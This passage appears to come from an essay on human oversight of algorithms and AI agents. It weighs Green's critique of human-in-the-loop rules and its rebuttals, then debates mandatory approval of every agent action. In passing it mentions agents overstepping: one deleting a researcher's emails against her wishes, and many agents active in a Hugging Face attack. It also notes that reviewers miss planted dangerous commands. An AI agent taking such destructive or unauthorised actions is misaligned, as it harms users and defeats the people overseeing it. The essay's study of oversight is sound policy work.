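Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that many such rules do more harm than good. They depend on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people can't do reliably. Green argues that the rules therefore create a false sense of security and help governments justify using algorithms that are too flawed or controversial to use at all. They also let agencies and software suppliers shift responsibility for the results onto frontline staff.

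Suppose a city buys software that flags families for benefit fraud, and critics show that it often flags innocent people. The city replies that a caseworker always makes the final decision. If she catches only one in ten wrong flags, her review barely reduces the harm, but it lets the city answer its critics and blame her when a family loses its benefits by mistake.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then get to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

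One reply is that people in the loop do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree that adding a person often fails to improve a system, but they list other purposes, such as explaining a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, or slowing a process down. A caseworker who rarely overturns the software might still give a family the chance to be heard. They want lawmakers to say what they expect the person in the loop to do, and then to regulate the person and the machine as one system. This is a good answer to critics who judge oversight only by how many errors it catches, but it doesn't help a city that has promised its residents that caseworkers will catch the mistakes.

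Another reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that a supervisor needs enough power over the system, enough information about it, control over her own behavior and suitable intentions. The researcher with the inbox lacked the power to stop her agent. Cigna's doctors had the power to refuse a denial, but at that speed they lacked the information they needed. This suggests that companies should fix whichever condition is missing before giving up on human oversight.

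Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, and the trials in Swedish breast screening and Kenyan clinics show that it can be met. Small agencies couldn't afford trials of that size, but they could plant known errors to test whether their staff catch them. An agency unwilling to do even that has little basis for calling its caseworkers a safeguard.

### Should people have to approve every action?

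Anthropic opposes laws that would require this. It argues that such requirements "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits" (quoted in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*). The company would rather have regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

Anthropic has a clear commercial interest in avoiding a law that requires human approval for every action, because it would make the company's products slower and more expensive to use. Anthropic sells access to agents, which are worth more to customers when they can work for hours without interruption. It also sells the automated check that replaces manual approval in Claude Code.

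The argument is still strong. Paid testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands in Anthropic's own study, and independent researchers have also found that people approve many actions they should refuse. People also can't review every action when many agents are running. About 1,200 agents took part in the activity around the Hugging Face attack. If each had taken one action a minute, and each action had taken a person six seconds to judge, OpenAI would have needed 120 people working without a break, few of whom would still have been reading carefully after the first hour.

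Manual approval can still be useful. In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action stopped more overreach than those who relied on standing rules. An approval gate built into the software would probably have saved the researcher's emails, because she would have noticed a request to delete them. In both cases, the actions were few and easy to understand.

Anthropic's preferred standard also has a weakness. A company can claim that its staff are "in a position to intervene" without showing that they intervene in time. OpenAI's staff were arguably in that position on June 27, when they had an alert, an explanation and the ability to stop the test. A rule requiring approval is at least easy to check, because an inspector can see whether the agent waits for it.

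Europe has not adopted the rule that Anthropic warns against, since Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt AI systems. A more useful rule would require approval only for a short list of actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records permanently or sending large payments, and would require software to enforce it. Companies could then choose how to supervise everything else, provided they test the method and pay for the damage when it fails. A company that has to compensate the customer, the patient or the owner of the hacked server has a reason to find out whether its reviewers are catching mistakes.
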